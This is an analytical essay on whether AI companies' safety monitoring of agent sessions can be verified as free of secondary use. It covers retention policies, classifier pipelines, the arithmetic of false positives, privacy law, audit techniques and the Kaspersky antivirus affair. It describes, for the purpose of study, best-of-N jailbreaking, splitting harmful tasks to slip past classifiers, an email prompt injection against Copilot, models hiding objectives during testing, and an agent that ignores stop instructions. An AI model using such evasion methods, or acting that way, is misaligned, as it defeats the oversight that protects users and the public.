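# Verifying that the safety monitoring of AI agents is not surveillance

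## How AI companies monitor the agents they deploy

Safety monitoring of AI agents means collecting and analysing records of their activity to detect misuse by customers or harmful behaviour by the agents themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell access to the most capable agents, all do this. They store records of what customers ask for and what the agents do in response, run automated scanners over them, and let employees read some of the records the scanners flag.

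Nothing in these monitoring systems is specific to abuse. A scanner that searches for requests to write malware can search for a competitor's product name, a protest or a person as soon as someone edits its target list (the categories, patterns or fingerprints it looks for). Secondary use means using monitoring data for any purpose other than the one the company stated when it collected the data. That purpose could be commercial, political or related to policing. The customer can't detect secondary use, because the reply looks the same whether the company ran only a malware check on the session or a market-research query as well. Verification here means finding evidence that would let users and third parties tell these two cases apart. How hard that is depends on what data the companies collect and where it goes.

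### What an agent's log contains

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more it acts in the world in pursuit of distant goals, without a person stepping in or spelling out the method. They call a system an agent when it has a good deal of agency. A chatbot that suggests a recipe has very little, while a program has much more if it is told to "fix the failing login test" and then opens the source files, edits them, runs the tests and submits the change. The company that runs an agent sees all the agent's inputs and outputs by default, because they pass through the company's computers, though Chan and colleagues point out that the company may choose not to collect them. A website or tool that the agent uses receives only its own part of the exchange.

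In a chat, the user decides what to type, but an agent gathers material for itself, and most of that never appears in the finished work. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of logs from coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, starts from this gap. Only the log shows which files an agent read before submitting a change, which commands it ran, and what it did when the tests failed.

The log also records secrets. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real coding sessions from April to October 2026, containing 102,233 raw records and 20,577 tool executions. Strings that looked like credentials, such as passwords and access keys, appeared in 1,326 records across 16 of the sessions. Only 208 matches were high-confidence, and these were repeats of just five access tokens. This is one small workplace corpus, so it can't establish an industry-wide rate. But secrets can enter a log during ordinary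 work. When an agent opens a configuration file that contains a key, the key is logged even though no one typed it.

Running an agent on one's own machine may not keep all code private. *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (2026) considers a setup in which a small local model does all the editing and asks a larger hosted model only for advice. The questions may still reveal private identifiers, file paths or source code to the provider.

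Agents also act through accounts that the user has connected, such as email, cloud storage or a bank. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that the share of agent tools that take actions (editing files, running code, moving money) rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. One of its cases is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker email the assistant instructions to send out a user's sensitive files. This access is a good reason to monitor an agent, but it also means that the monitor's records include other people's mail.

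### One coding session, from the laptop to the reviewer

When a developer runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a laptop, the first data to leave the machine is telemetry, which is information that software sends its maker about its own operation and surroundings. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the program reports latency, reliability and usage patterns but no code or file paths, and the developer can turn this off. Error reports go to an outside firm, Sentry, and have a separate switch. When the agent wants to read a web page, the program first sends the site's hostname, without the rest of the address, to Anthropic to be compared with a safety blocklist. This check runs even if the developer reaches the model through Amazon's or Google's cloud. The general switch for non-essential traffic doesn't turn it off, but a separate setting does. The check shows why safety monitoring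 is hard to separate from surveillance, because the hostnames used to protect the agent from malicious sites also form a list of the sites it visited.

Claude Code's model runs on a server, so Claude Code has to send every prompt over the network, including the files and command output it has just collected. By default, it also keeps a plaintext copy of the session on the developer's laptop for 30 days. If the developer uses the web version instead, Anthropic clones the repository into a virtual machine that it manages, but the developer's GitHub credentials never enter that machine. Anthropic also routes the machine's outbound traffic through a proxy for audit logging and abuse prevention.

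In the local version, everything so far happens on the developer's own machine or on the network connection leaving it. The rest happens on Anthropic's side.

Monitoring starts with classifiers, which are models or rules that score content for a category of harm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several running at once, each a specially prompted or trained version of Claude that checks for one kind of violation during the session. If one detects possible malware, the system can add to Claude's standing instructions to make the answer more guarded. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer altogether. Srikumar and Nguyen put the added computation for one Anthropic system at 23%, which fell to about 1% once the company ran a light check on all traffic and reserved the heavy analysis for the small share it flagged.

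Next the provider stores the session, usually with the scores. This allows cross-session detection, the analysis of many interactions together to find abuse that no single one reveals. Anthropic does part of this through hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes each interaction and a second pass over the summaries looks for trouble at the account level. Investigators also compare activity such as sudden spikes with an account's typical usage, and cross-reference outside threat data. Under monitoring, Anthropic also lists a tool that groups conversations by topic to measure how people use Claude, and that has contributed to research on the emotional effects of using it. Anthropic says such research can inform its safeguards, and it may, but it is a fairly different purpose from catching malware authors, and it shows that the meaning of "safety" can broaden considerably without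 anyone acting in bad faith.

People review what gets flagged. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained staff read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, then decide whether it breaks the rules, needs a closer look or can be dismissed. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists escalating responses for its Gemini programming interface: an email asking about the use, temporary limits, temporary suspension and, for serious violations, permanent closure, which can extend to the customer's other Google services. Customers can appeal a suspension or closure. OpenAI looks for other accounts belonging to a banned user, and it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

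One account is publicly known to have gone through nearly all of these stages. It was a ChatGPT account and not a coding agent's, but the steps are the same. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that, according to police, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, in western Canada, in February 2026. A letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, describes how the company handled the suspect's account. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers found a violation and banned it, but did not refer it to the police because they saw no credible and imminent planning. OpenAI later loosened its referral criteria, so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for a case to qualify. O'Leary writes that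 the company would refer the same account under the newer rules. The suspect also turned out to have a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders had missed.

The company's threshold for reporting a user to the police changed between 2025 and 2026, but the product looked the same to users. The log and flag that led to a ban in 2025 would have led to a police report in 2026. For verification, this change is more useful to know about than whether the company should have called the police, which is how the case is usually discussed.

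### What the companies keep, and for how long

Most of the published limits apply to storage. The default rules in force in late 2026 are set out in OpenAI's API documentation (an API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model), in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and, for personal plans, *How long do you store my data?*, and in Google's separate rules for its cloud customers. Anthropic applies a stricter rule to its most capable models and explains it in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

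| Service | What the company stores | Default period | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses, classifier outputs | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; approved customers can have their content left out |
| Anthropic API | Inputs and outputs | Up to 30 days | Flagged content up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| Anthropic personal plans | Chats and coding sessions | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; the same 2 and 7 years if flagged |
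| Anthropic most capable models | All prompts and outputs, on every platform | 30 days, from June 9, 2026 | Longer if flagged or if the law requires it |
| Google Gemini API | Prompts, context, outputs | 55 days | |
| Google Cloud, ordinary models | Prompts that need investigation after a classifier alert | Up to 90 days | Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt |
| Google Cloud, listed Anthropic and OpenAI models | All prompts and responses | Up to 30 days | Exemption needs the model maker's approval |

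The important exceptions concern zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's commitment not to store prompts and outputs once it has processed a request. OpenAI grants ZDR to customers it approves, with limits. If a scanner suspects that an uploaded image shows child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review regardless of the contract. After written notice, it may also make particular models ineligible for a customer's ZDR where that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. It may then store whatever its classifiers flag in that customer's use of those models, and let staff read it. The ordinary endpoints for model responses are eligible for ZDR, but the endpoint named for agents is not. Content sent there goes into the 30-day logs, and OpenAI keeps the agent's working state until the customer deletes it.

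Anthropic's rule of June 9, 2026 went further, because it applied to everyone who used a class of model. Until then, a business with ZDR could use any Claude model on those terms. The new rule required storage of all prompts and outputs for the models Anthropic calls Mythos-class, beginning with Claude Mythos 5 and the more widely available Claude Fable 5. It also covered traffic that came through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, an analyst firm's advice to corporate buyers, warned that this overrode zero-retention agreements that businesses had already negotiated. Personal subscribers noticed no change, since Anthropic already stored their sessions. The company has since extended the rule to each successor, most recently Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models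 and gives the storage period as "at least 30 days".

Some businesses have received a temporary exemption while Anthropic prepares a replacement. Anthropic still runs its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems on all their traffic, since zero retention covers only storage.

Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can open a retained conversation from these models. An automated flag can give a small set of approved reviewers controlled access, and a tamper-proof log records each use. Google restricts review of flagged Gemini content to authorised employees using an internal review platform. On Google Cloud, under Google's own rules for ordinary models and for its own frontier models, customers on the standard online terms are subject to human review, while those with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. In general, large customers can negotiate less scrutiny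 than small ones.

Google Cloud lets customers encrypt data under keys they manage themselves, but Google does not apply those keys to its abuse-monitoring logs. Google's *Data logging and sharing* covers a second set of Gemini records, which belong to the developer. This logging is on by default for some kinds of call, and for others in projects created on or after October 26, 2026. The developer can switch it off, but doing so does not affect the abuse-monitoring logs, which Google holds separately.

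### The providers' case for keeping data

Anthropic's leading example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will slip past the safeguards. Some invented numbers show why this works. If each variation has a 0.5% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is

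$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{500} \approx 0.92.$$

A classifier that judges each request alone and then discards it treats an attack made up of 500 requests as 500 separate oddities, nearly all of which the model refused. Anyone who can compare the requests will recognize the attack after a few dozen. Anthropic argues that state-sponsored espionage and data extortion also show up only across many requests.

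Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen or misappropriated credentials belonging to business customers. If an intruder uses a bank's access key, each request looks as if it came from the bank. Detecting the intruder means noticing a departure from the bank's normal traffic, which requires a record of that traffic. OpenAI makes much the same argument in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which mentions repeated probing of safeguards, coordination across accounts and threats disguised as routine research. It also mentions an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop, a danger that involves no malicious user.

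Anthropic also gave accuracy as a reason for the rule when it launched it, CMOtech UK reported. More context should reduce the filters' false positives.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), a paper by outside researchers, treats splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces as a real evasion method. It cites an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic, whose operators broke multi-stage intrusions into requests that each looked plausible. The paper acknowledges that analysis across sessions needs a stable identifier, such as an account, and that a determined attacker can rotate accounts. It suggests making disposable identities harder to create, for instance through stronger identity or payment checks. This would require providers to know more about who their users are, in addition to what they do.

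The case for looking across sessions seems sound, but it gives weaker support to the particular arrangement of June 2026. Looking across sessions requires that the data be stored somewhere for long enough to compare, and that a program be able to read it. It does not require the provider to hold the data, as the providers soon conceded. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) and Anthropic's own announcement show that, within three months of the rule, OpenAI and Anthropic had both presented systems for businesses that leave the logs under the customer's control. The length of storage also looks partly conventional. Google keeps content for 55 days in one product and up to 30 in another for the same stated purpose, a difference that is hard to explain by the needs of detection alone.

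### Why most flagged sessions are innocent

How good would the scanner have to be? Suppose a company handles 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are abusive, and has a detector that catches 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are illustrative. The detector flags 90 abusive sessions and 9,999 ordinary ones (1% of 999,900), or 10,089 in all. The chance that a flagged session is really abusive is

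$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} = \frac{90}{10{,}089} \approx 0.9\%,$$

or about one in 112. A detector that sounds excellent produces a pile in which 99% of the sessions belong to people who did nothing wrong, simply because abuse is so rare to begin with.

Reviewing the flagged sessions at five minutes each would take 841 hours, or 105 working days. If the million sessions arrive daily, the company needs about 105 full-time reviewers. Catching more of the abuse would hardly change this, since a detector that missed nothing would flag 10,099 sessions. Lowering the false-positive rate would reduce the workload much more. At a rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag about 1,090 sessions, 8% of them abusive, and at 0.01% it would flag about 190, nearly half of them abusive. Srikumar and Nguyen find the same problem in corporate security teams, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of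 them false, and miss critical ones.

The usual remedy is to run a second, more expensive check on whatever the first one flags. If that check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, it passes on 81 abusive sessions and about 100 innocent ones, which a few people can handle. It also misses nine abusive sessions that the first check caught, bringing the total missed to 19. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because both checks will tend to wrongly flag an unusual but legitimate session for the same reason, such as when a security researcher tests their own employer's network.

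False alarms take up reviewers' time and can also cause innocent sessions to be stored for longer. Under Anthropic's published retention rules for business customers, a session flagged by the classifiers can be stored for up to two years instead of 30 days, even if no person has confirmed the flag. If the company's detector behaved like the one in the example, 9,999 innocent sessions would become eligible for the longer period. Many of those would be agent sessions containing files and keys.

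The arithmetic also makes the monitors hard to check. An outsider who learned that 99% of the sessions a company's reviewers opened belonged to innocent people could not tell from that whether the company was conducting surveillance, because an honest safety team with a good detector would get the same figure. If someone inside the company added the sessions of 50 journalists to the queue, it would grow by half a percent, from 10,089 to 10,139, and each of the 50 would look like another false positive.

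According to CMOtech UK, Anthropic promised when it introduced the June rule not to use the retained data to train new models or for any non-safety purpose. Google makes a similar promise about its abuse-monitoring logs. The companies may well be keeping these promises. But classification, storage, comparison across accounts and human review all happen on computers that customers cannot inspect, and each company can change its target lists and thresholds on its own. What evidence would show that this pipeline is used only for safety?

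## What can be checked in principle, and why purpose cannot be observed

Under the usual scholarly definitions, safety monitoring is a form of surveillance. *Surveillance* (Lyon, 2022) defines surveillance as "focused, systematic and routine attention to personal details" with the aim of influencing, managing, protecting or directing people. A company that scores every session for malware and keeps the results by account meets this definition, because it routinely monitors what people do in order to protect others. This monitoring also fits Roger Clarke's definition of dataveillance, quoted by the research centre REPHRAIN, as the systematic use of personal data systems to investigate or monitor what people do or communicate.

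For Lyon, surveillance can be appropriate vigilance against attack, disease or crime, so the word isn't an accusation. In workplaces, people use "surveillance" and "monitoring" interchangeably. The choice of word mostly reflects what they care about, which tends to be power and politics for those who say "surveillance" and effectiveness for those who say "monitoring".

So no evidence could show that safety monitoring isn't surveillance in Lyon's sense. The live dispute is narrower, and concerns only secondary use.

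### Two tests for a wrongful use

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed one test, contextual integrity, two decades ago. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy. She describes any flow by five parameters: the sender, recipient, subject, type of information, and transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. A flow respects privacy if all five fit the legitimate norms of the social setting.

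In a coding session, the sender is the developer's machine and the recipient is the provider's safety team. The subjects are the developer and anyone whose data is in the files, and the information is code, commands and sometimes passwords. The transmission principle might be that the provider reads the log only to detect misuse and deletes it after 30 days. If the safety team then passed the log to the product team, it wouldn't break a rule against sharing with third parties, because the log would still be inside the company. But Nissenbaum identifies recipients by their role, so the recipient would have changed. The company would also have broken the transmission principle, and the developer can't see either parameter.

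Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), objects that the theory is too indeterminate to serve as law. To judge a new technology, an analyst must choose an older setting to compare it with. If the flow of information departs from that setting's norms, the analyst must decide whether the departure serves the setting's purposes or wider moral and political values. Diamantis predicts that well-funded companies would win most of these arguments in court. The worry applies to coding agents, which could be compared to a hired contractor (who shouldn't keep copies of the client's files) or to a bank (which customers expect to scan payments for fraud). It matters less in flagrant cases, since neither a contractor nor a bank may pass a client's plans to a rival.

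The legal test is purpose limitation. Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, requires that personal data be "collected for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and forbids later processing that is incompatible with them. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), guidance from European data protection authorities on the same rule in an earlier directive, explains that a new purpose isn't automatically incompatible. An assessor weighs how closely the two purposes relate, what people could reasonably expect in that context, how sensitive the data is and how the new use affects the people concerned, and what safeguards the company applies. Using flagged sessions to improve the malware classifier would probably pass, but using them to rank customers as potential rivals would fail on the first two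 factors alone.

The same guidance warns that "IT-security purposes" without more detail is usually too vague to count as a specified purpose. "Safety" seems no more specific. The rule also covers only personal data, and much of a firm's source code isn't about any person, so a provider that mined code for product ideas might more clearly breach its contract than the GDPR. The rule is also weaker for research. In a 2026 negotiating paper, the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed treating scientific research as a compatible purpose without a separate test, though its draft definition of research requires independence and verifiable results. Under that proposal, a provider whose studies of customer conversations met the definition would have less to justify.

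Article 5(2), reproduced in Eduverse's *Principles relating to processing of personal data*, makes the company responsible for complying and for being able to demonstrate that it does. In practice, much of the evidence is the company's own documents. The Working Party warns that a company's stated purpose may not be its actual one.

### Two agents that a user cannot tell apart

Suppose a developer asks two coding agents, A and B, to fix the same failing login test. Both agents upload the same files, use the same model, run the same malware classifier and return the same patch. Both makers keep the logs for 30 days. Every night, B's maker also runs a second classifier over its stored logs to score each session for signs that the customer is building a competing product, and its strategy team reads the scores. Because the scoring happens overnight, B replies as quickly as A.

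The argument that the developer can't discover this has three premises:

1. The developer's test can draw only on what the developer sends and what comes back, including timing and error messages.
2. A and B return the same thing for every possible sequence of inputs.
3. A test gives the same verdict on the same evidence.

Write $V_A(x)$ for everything the developer receives from A after sending $x$, and $T$ for the test. Then

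$$V_A(x) = V_B(x) \text{ for all } x \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T(x, V_A(x)) = T(x, V_B(x)) \text{ for all } x.$$

Any test gives the same result for both makers, so it cannot implicate B's maker without falsely implicating A's. Language models answer with some randomness, so strictly it is the probabilities of each result that are equal. If A passes a test 95% of the time, so does B. Cleverer prompts don't help, because the second premise covers every prompt, including those chosen in response to earlier answers.

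Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, proved related results about websites that track their visitors. They start from noninterference, which means that changes to the sensitive inputs never change what a given observer sees. An outsider who can neither read the code nor reset the system can't soundly establish that noninterference fails, because a system that ignored its inputs might have produced the same outputs by coincidence. The outsider can't soundly establish that it holds either, because the system might have reacted to an input nobody tried.

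Tschantz and colleagues get around the first problem statistically. Researchers create many user profiles, randomly vary one trait, and check whether the outputs differ by more than chance would explain. Tschantz and colleagues left the detection of noninterference to future work. They discuss an earlier experiment by Latanya Sweeney, in which searches for characteristically black names brought up more of one company's ads containing the word "arrested" than searches for characteristically white names did. This works because users see the ads. Users never see the scores in B's table, so a user's experiment would find nothing, however large it was.

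The developer could also set a trap by putting a made-up product name in the repository, which might then turn up somewhere it shouldn't. Mapmakers similarly insert fictitious streets to expose copying, and companies give each business partner a mailing list with different fake addresses. This would catch a careless provider, but if the name never turns up, that is only weak evidence that the provider is innocent. B's strategy team may have used the scores only to decide which market to enter next, in which case the name would never appear in public.

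The same problem arises in testing the model itself. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model with no hidden objective. The paper calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. "We use your logs only for safety" is fragile when the only evidence for it is how the product behaves.

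### Where the premises give way

The third premise is hard to dispute, but the first describes a current arrangement that people can change. Developers can take apart the program on their own laptops and read its network traffic, and outside inspection of this kind found a hidden marker in Claude Code. An auditor can inspect the provider's side. Hardware can sign a statement of which code it is running, a technique called remote attestation. A court can order the company to produce documents, and an employee can talk. These methods let outsiders observe more, including things that differ between A and B. B's maker has a scheduled job, a table and a group of people who read it, and someone with enough access could find them.

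The second premise fails if B's maker can't do the extra scoring undetected. The overnight job has nothing to read if the logs stay with the customer, if the customer encrypts them under its own keys, or if the provider deletes each session at once. None of these measures is complete. The model has to read a prompt to answer it, so B's maker could score the session while it is running, unless the processing takes place in hardware that even the operator can't read. Deletion also brings back the original problem, since a customer can't see whether a copy survived. Still, taking away the provider's ability to misuse the logs seems more reliable than inspecting what it does with them, because an auditor would have to find B's table, while a provider that never held the data could not have made one.

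*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use and finds that fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them. But that readiness assumes a cooperative company and a user of low or medium capability. When the concern is secondary use, the company is the party under suspicion, so the count of fifteen is less reassuring. The paper estimates that attestation of a model's computation is about two to three years from deployment, and that zero-knowledge proofs, which would show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its data, are roughly five to ten years away.

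### A complete log still does not show purpose

An auditor with a full record of who did what with every session could determine whether B's table exists, but not always why someone opened a file.

*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) considers a hospital physician who sends a patient's X-ray to the physician's own private practice for further analysis. Hospital rules allow this for treatment but not for profit. In the paper's model, the first X-ray gives a diagnosis 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the physician needs the private practice's test, which succeeds 80% of the time. The auditor works out what someone planning only for treatment would do, then compares this with the log.

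If the X-ray had already provided a diagnosis and the physician sent it on anyway, no plan aimed at treatment explains the referral, and the auditor has found a violation. If the X-ray was inconclusive, a conscientious doctor and a doctor who wanted the fee would both send it on. Tschantz and colleagues therefore consider proving compliance with an "only for treatment" rule "practically impossible". They add that this matters little, because a physician with the wrong motive is at least doing the right things.

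That reassurance applies only partly to AI companies. A reviewer who opens a flagged session from a rival firm has followed the rules but can still remember what was in it. The method still suggests a useful rule, that every access must have a recorded trigger, such as a classifier flag or a user's complaint. Opening a journalist's session without one is then a violation that an auditor can find. Someone who wanted to read that session would have to create a flag, so control of the target list is very important.

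The same analysis shows that some promises are easier to check than others. To check a rule of the form "not for profit", the auditor works out what someone seeking profit would have done. If the log is complete and contains no such actions, the rule was followed. An auditor can check the promise "we do not use logs to identify competitors" this way, but not "we use logs only for safety". The drawback is that someone has to think of each forbidden use in advance.

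### From one promise to eight claims

The claim that a provider monitors agents only for safety is too broad to test as a whole. It can be divided into claims about what the provider collects, what it computes, what it looks for, what the monitoring outputs, who reads the output, how long the provider keeps records, what happens as a result, and who can change any of this. Each requires different evidence.

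| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider collects | Inspection of the program and its network traffic | What the server records or infers later |
| What function it applies | Attestation of the running code; a cryptographic proof of the computation | Other code running on a copy |
| What the target list holds | An auditor's reading of the list; a commitment published in advance | Whether each entry belongs there |
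| What comes out | Attested code with a fixed output format; alerts that the customer can read before sending | What the recipient does with an alert |
| Who can read the data | Access records checked by an auditor; encryption under the customer's keys | Misuse by people with permitted access |
| How long it lasts | Audits of deletion; customer custody of the logs | Copies made earlier |
| What the provider uses it for | Audits, court records, testimony from staff; transparency reports for disclosures to governments | Uses that left no record |
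| Who can change any of these | Approval records; a public, append-only list of software versions | Whether those people approve a bad change |

The rows depend on one another. An attested scanner with a flawless target list proves little if the provider copies the session before the scanner receives it, or can replace the scanner later. A claim that the data is used only for a stated purpose covers every copy of the data, wherever it is.

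*Accountable Algorithms* (2016), which summarizes work by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and others, recommends that overseers think in terms of invariants, facts about a system that stay true whatever its input. It also recommends that designers build systems so that overseers can check the invariants that matter. For an agent's logs, a suitable invariant might be that readable session content exists only inside one sealed area, and that nothing leaves this area except the reply to the user and a category and severity for the safety team. This invariant doesn't mention purpose, but if it holds, most secondary uses are impossible whatever anyone at the company intends. The company could still use the category and severity for other purposes, so the target list still matters.

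### When people disagree about what safety is

Suppose that an auditor has confirmed every row for some provider, and the target list includes "suspected resale of access" and "suspected model copying". Model copying here means that a customer is collecting the model's answers to train a rival model. The scanner does exactly what the company said, but it is still unclear whether it is doing safety work.

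There is a fair argument that scanning for resellers and model copying is safety monitoring. A reseller hides its customers from the provider, so someone banned for writing malware can return through the reseller's account. A copied model may reproduce dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. But both scans also protect the provider's revenue, so a company with no interest in safety would have good reason to run them. Many accounts sharing one payment method, or thousands of systematic questions, could indicate a reseller, a copier or someone probing the safeguards. If B's terms forbade customers to build rival models with its outputs, its maker could even say that the overnight scorer in the example was merely looking for breaches of those terms.

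Verification can't resolve this. Nissenbaum observes that the purposes of a social setting are its most important feature and often its most disputed one: people who agree that medicine should relieve pain still disagree over whether prevention matters more than cure. The Working Party's more practical guidance asks companies to specify each purpose separately, and not to use one broad purpose to justify processing that is only remotely related to it. A provider that followed this advice would list resale and model copying as separate purposes, each with its own retention period and readers. Customers who accept malware scanning but object to commercial enforcement would then know what they were objecting to. The provider would also list reports to the police separately. OpenAI has already changed its threshold for these reports once.

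### Would checkable rules help abusers?

Companies have a serious reason to keep target lists private. If a scanner looks for a particular string in known malware and the company publishes that string, the malware's developers learn what to change. An attacker who knows how many refused requests trigger a review can stop one short of that number.

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that blanket claims of this kind are overblown. Whether disclosure lets people game a system depends on how closely the features it measures are tied to what the system is meant to detect, how easily people can change those features, and whether changing them leads to a wrong decision. Disclosing a malware string makes gaming easy on all three counts, because the string is only loosely linked to harm, an attacker can change it in seconds, and the scanner then misses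 real malware. By contrast, a statement that the list contains no political topics and no competitors' names gives an attacker nothing useful, and it is what most users would want to know. Companies could therefore publish the categories and exclusions while keeping the exact patterns and thresholds secret.

The secret part of the list can also be checked. An auditor can read it under a confidentiality agreement, or the company can publish a cryptographic commitment, a fingerprint of the list that doesn't reveal its contents but lets a later inspector tell whether the list was changed. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies this idea to court-ordered surveillance, where judges, police and technology companies would publish commitments to actions that must stay secret temporarily. Both methods have risks, since an auditor can leak the list and a commitment doesn't prevent the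 list from being bad. But they do meet the objection to publication, because neither requires the company to publish the list.

*Algorithmic opacity as a principal-agent problem*, a 2026 article by the same two scholars, argues that worries about gaming, when given as a reason for secrecy, can mask self-serving behaviour by decision-makers. It proposes examining the pattern of errors and how outcomes differ across groups, which an outsider could do without learning the rules. This would help reveal the 50 journalists' sessions hidden among the false positives in the earlier example. Suppose 2,000 of that example's million sessions belonged to journalists. A 1% false-positive rate would flag about 20 of them, and the 50 hidden sessions would bring the number to about 70. An auditor who saw only the total number of flags would miss this, but one who could break the flags down by occupation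 would have reason to ask why journalists appeared more than three times as often as expected. However, someone would first have to know which customers were journalists.

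## The record of antivirus and endpoint security software

Antivirus companies have faced this question for longer than AI companies. Their programs can read every file on a computer, and customers have to trust the maker's claim that the software looks only for malware. In several cases, researchers, journalists or regulators later learned much of what the maker did with the data.

### How the software works

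An antivirus program compares files with signatures, patterns that identify known malware. The maker's analysts write new signatures as new malware appears, and the program downloads them, sometimes daily. Malware can hide deep in the operating system, so the program runs in the kernel, the core of that system, where it can access everything. When it finds a suspicious file, it may upload a copy to the maker for analysis.

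Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software for organisations. It records activity on each computer, such as which programs start and which commands they run, and reports it to a central console or the vendor's cloud. An analyst can then trace how an intruder got in and where they went next.

Antivirus and endpoint security software is closer to the monitoring of AI agents than any other widely used product. An endpoint detection and response (EDR) record, like an AI agent's log, lists files opened, commands run and connections made. Signatures are a list of what the software searches for, and its maker can change them overnight. A file that the software uploads corresponds to a flagged agent session, which an employee may read.

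### The archive from Maryland

In October 2017, The Wall Street Journal reported that a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA) had taken highly classified files home. Russian hackers allegedly stole the files after antivirus software from the Moscow-based company Kaspersky detected them on the contractor's computer. According to DW's *Kaspersky denies aiding Russia*, The New York Times reported that Israeli officials had learned of this by hacking into Kaspersky's network and had told the United States.

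Kaspersky published preliminary findings on October 25, 2017, and further ones on November 16. Its fullest account is the *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident*. In 2014, the company's analysts were hunting the Equation Group, a team of hackers widely linked to the NSA. They had sent customers' machines "silent" test signatures, which report a match to the company without alerting the user. In September 2014, 43 of these signatures produced about 2.2 million matches, and two signatures accounted for 93% of the total. Most of the matches the company later examined came from victims of the group or were false positives.

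One match, flagged on September 11, was a compressed archive on a computer in Maryland, according to Vice's *Internal Kaspersky Investigation Says NSA Worker's Computer Was Infested with Malware*. Because an archive is a single file, the software uploaded all of it, including hacking tools, their source code and four Word documents with classification markings. By the company's account, the analyst who opened it told the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the archive deleted, and the company kept only the malware.

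The company offered another explanation for how the files might have reached Russia. On October 4, 2014, someone using the same computer installed a pirated copy of Microsoft Office that contained a backdoor, so other intruders may have had access.

| Claim | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| The software uploaded source code and four marked documents | Kaspersky's own admission |
| Kaspersky deleted the archive and gave it to no one | Kaspersky's word |
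| The software searched for secret files by keyword | A press report, which Kaspersky denied; nobody has published such a signature |
| The Russian government obtained the files through Kaspersky | Press reports |
| Another intruder could have taken them | Kaspersky's own alert records |

The keyword allegation is the most relevant, because it would mean that Kaspersky had used a malware scanner to spy. Fortune (2017) reported the company's denial. Kaspersky says it searched its signature database for classification markings and found none. It did find a 2015 signature containing the patterns "\*secret\*" and "\*pass\*", which looks incriminating. Kaspersky says an analyst wrote it to catch TeamSpy, a spying program that searched victims' computers for files with such names. The signature matched only if the patterns appeared inside the malware itself. Kaspersky suggests that a spy watching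 the analyst's screen could have drawn the wrong conclusion. This explanation is plausible, so an auditor who reads a target list also needs to know what each entry applies to.

Kaspersky's best argument is that outsiders can check its signatures. A second team reviews each signature before release, and rivals and independent researchers regularly analyze the released ones, so somebody should have noticed a signature designed to find secret documents. This is good evidence about signatures sent to millions of customers. It is weaker evidence about a signature sent to a handful of machines for a day, and it doesn't show what the company does with a file after collecting it.

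The investigation's records supported the company's defence, but they also showed how detailed a history the company keeps of a user's computer. Three years after the event, it could work out that the user was in the Baltimore area, name the folder that held the pirated software and list the 121 other malware alerts on the machine over two months. The company said it could not identify the user, and it declined to publish the file paths on privacy grounds.

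### Why opening the source code did not satisfy the US government

On September 13, 2017, before these stories appeared, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to identify any Kaspersky products on their systems within 30 days and to begin removing them within 90. The following month, Kaspersky offered its source code and future updates for outside inspection, DW reported.

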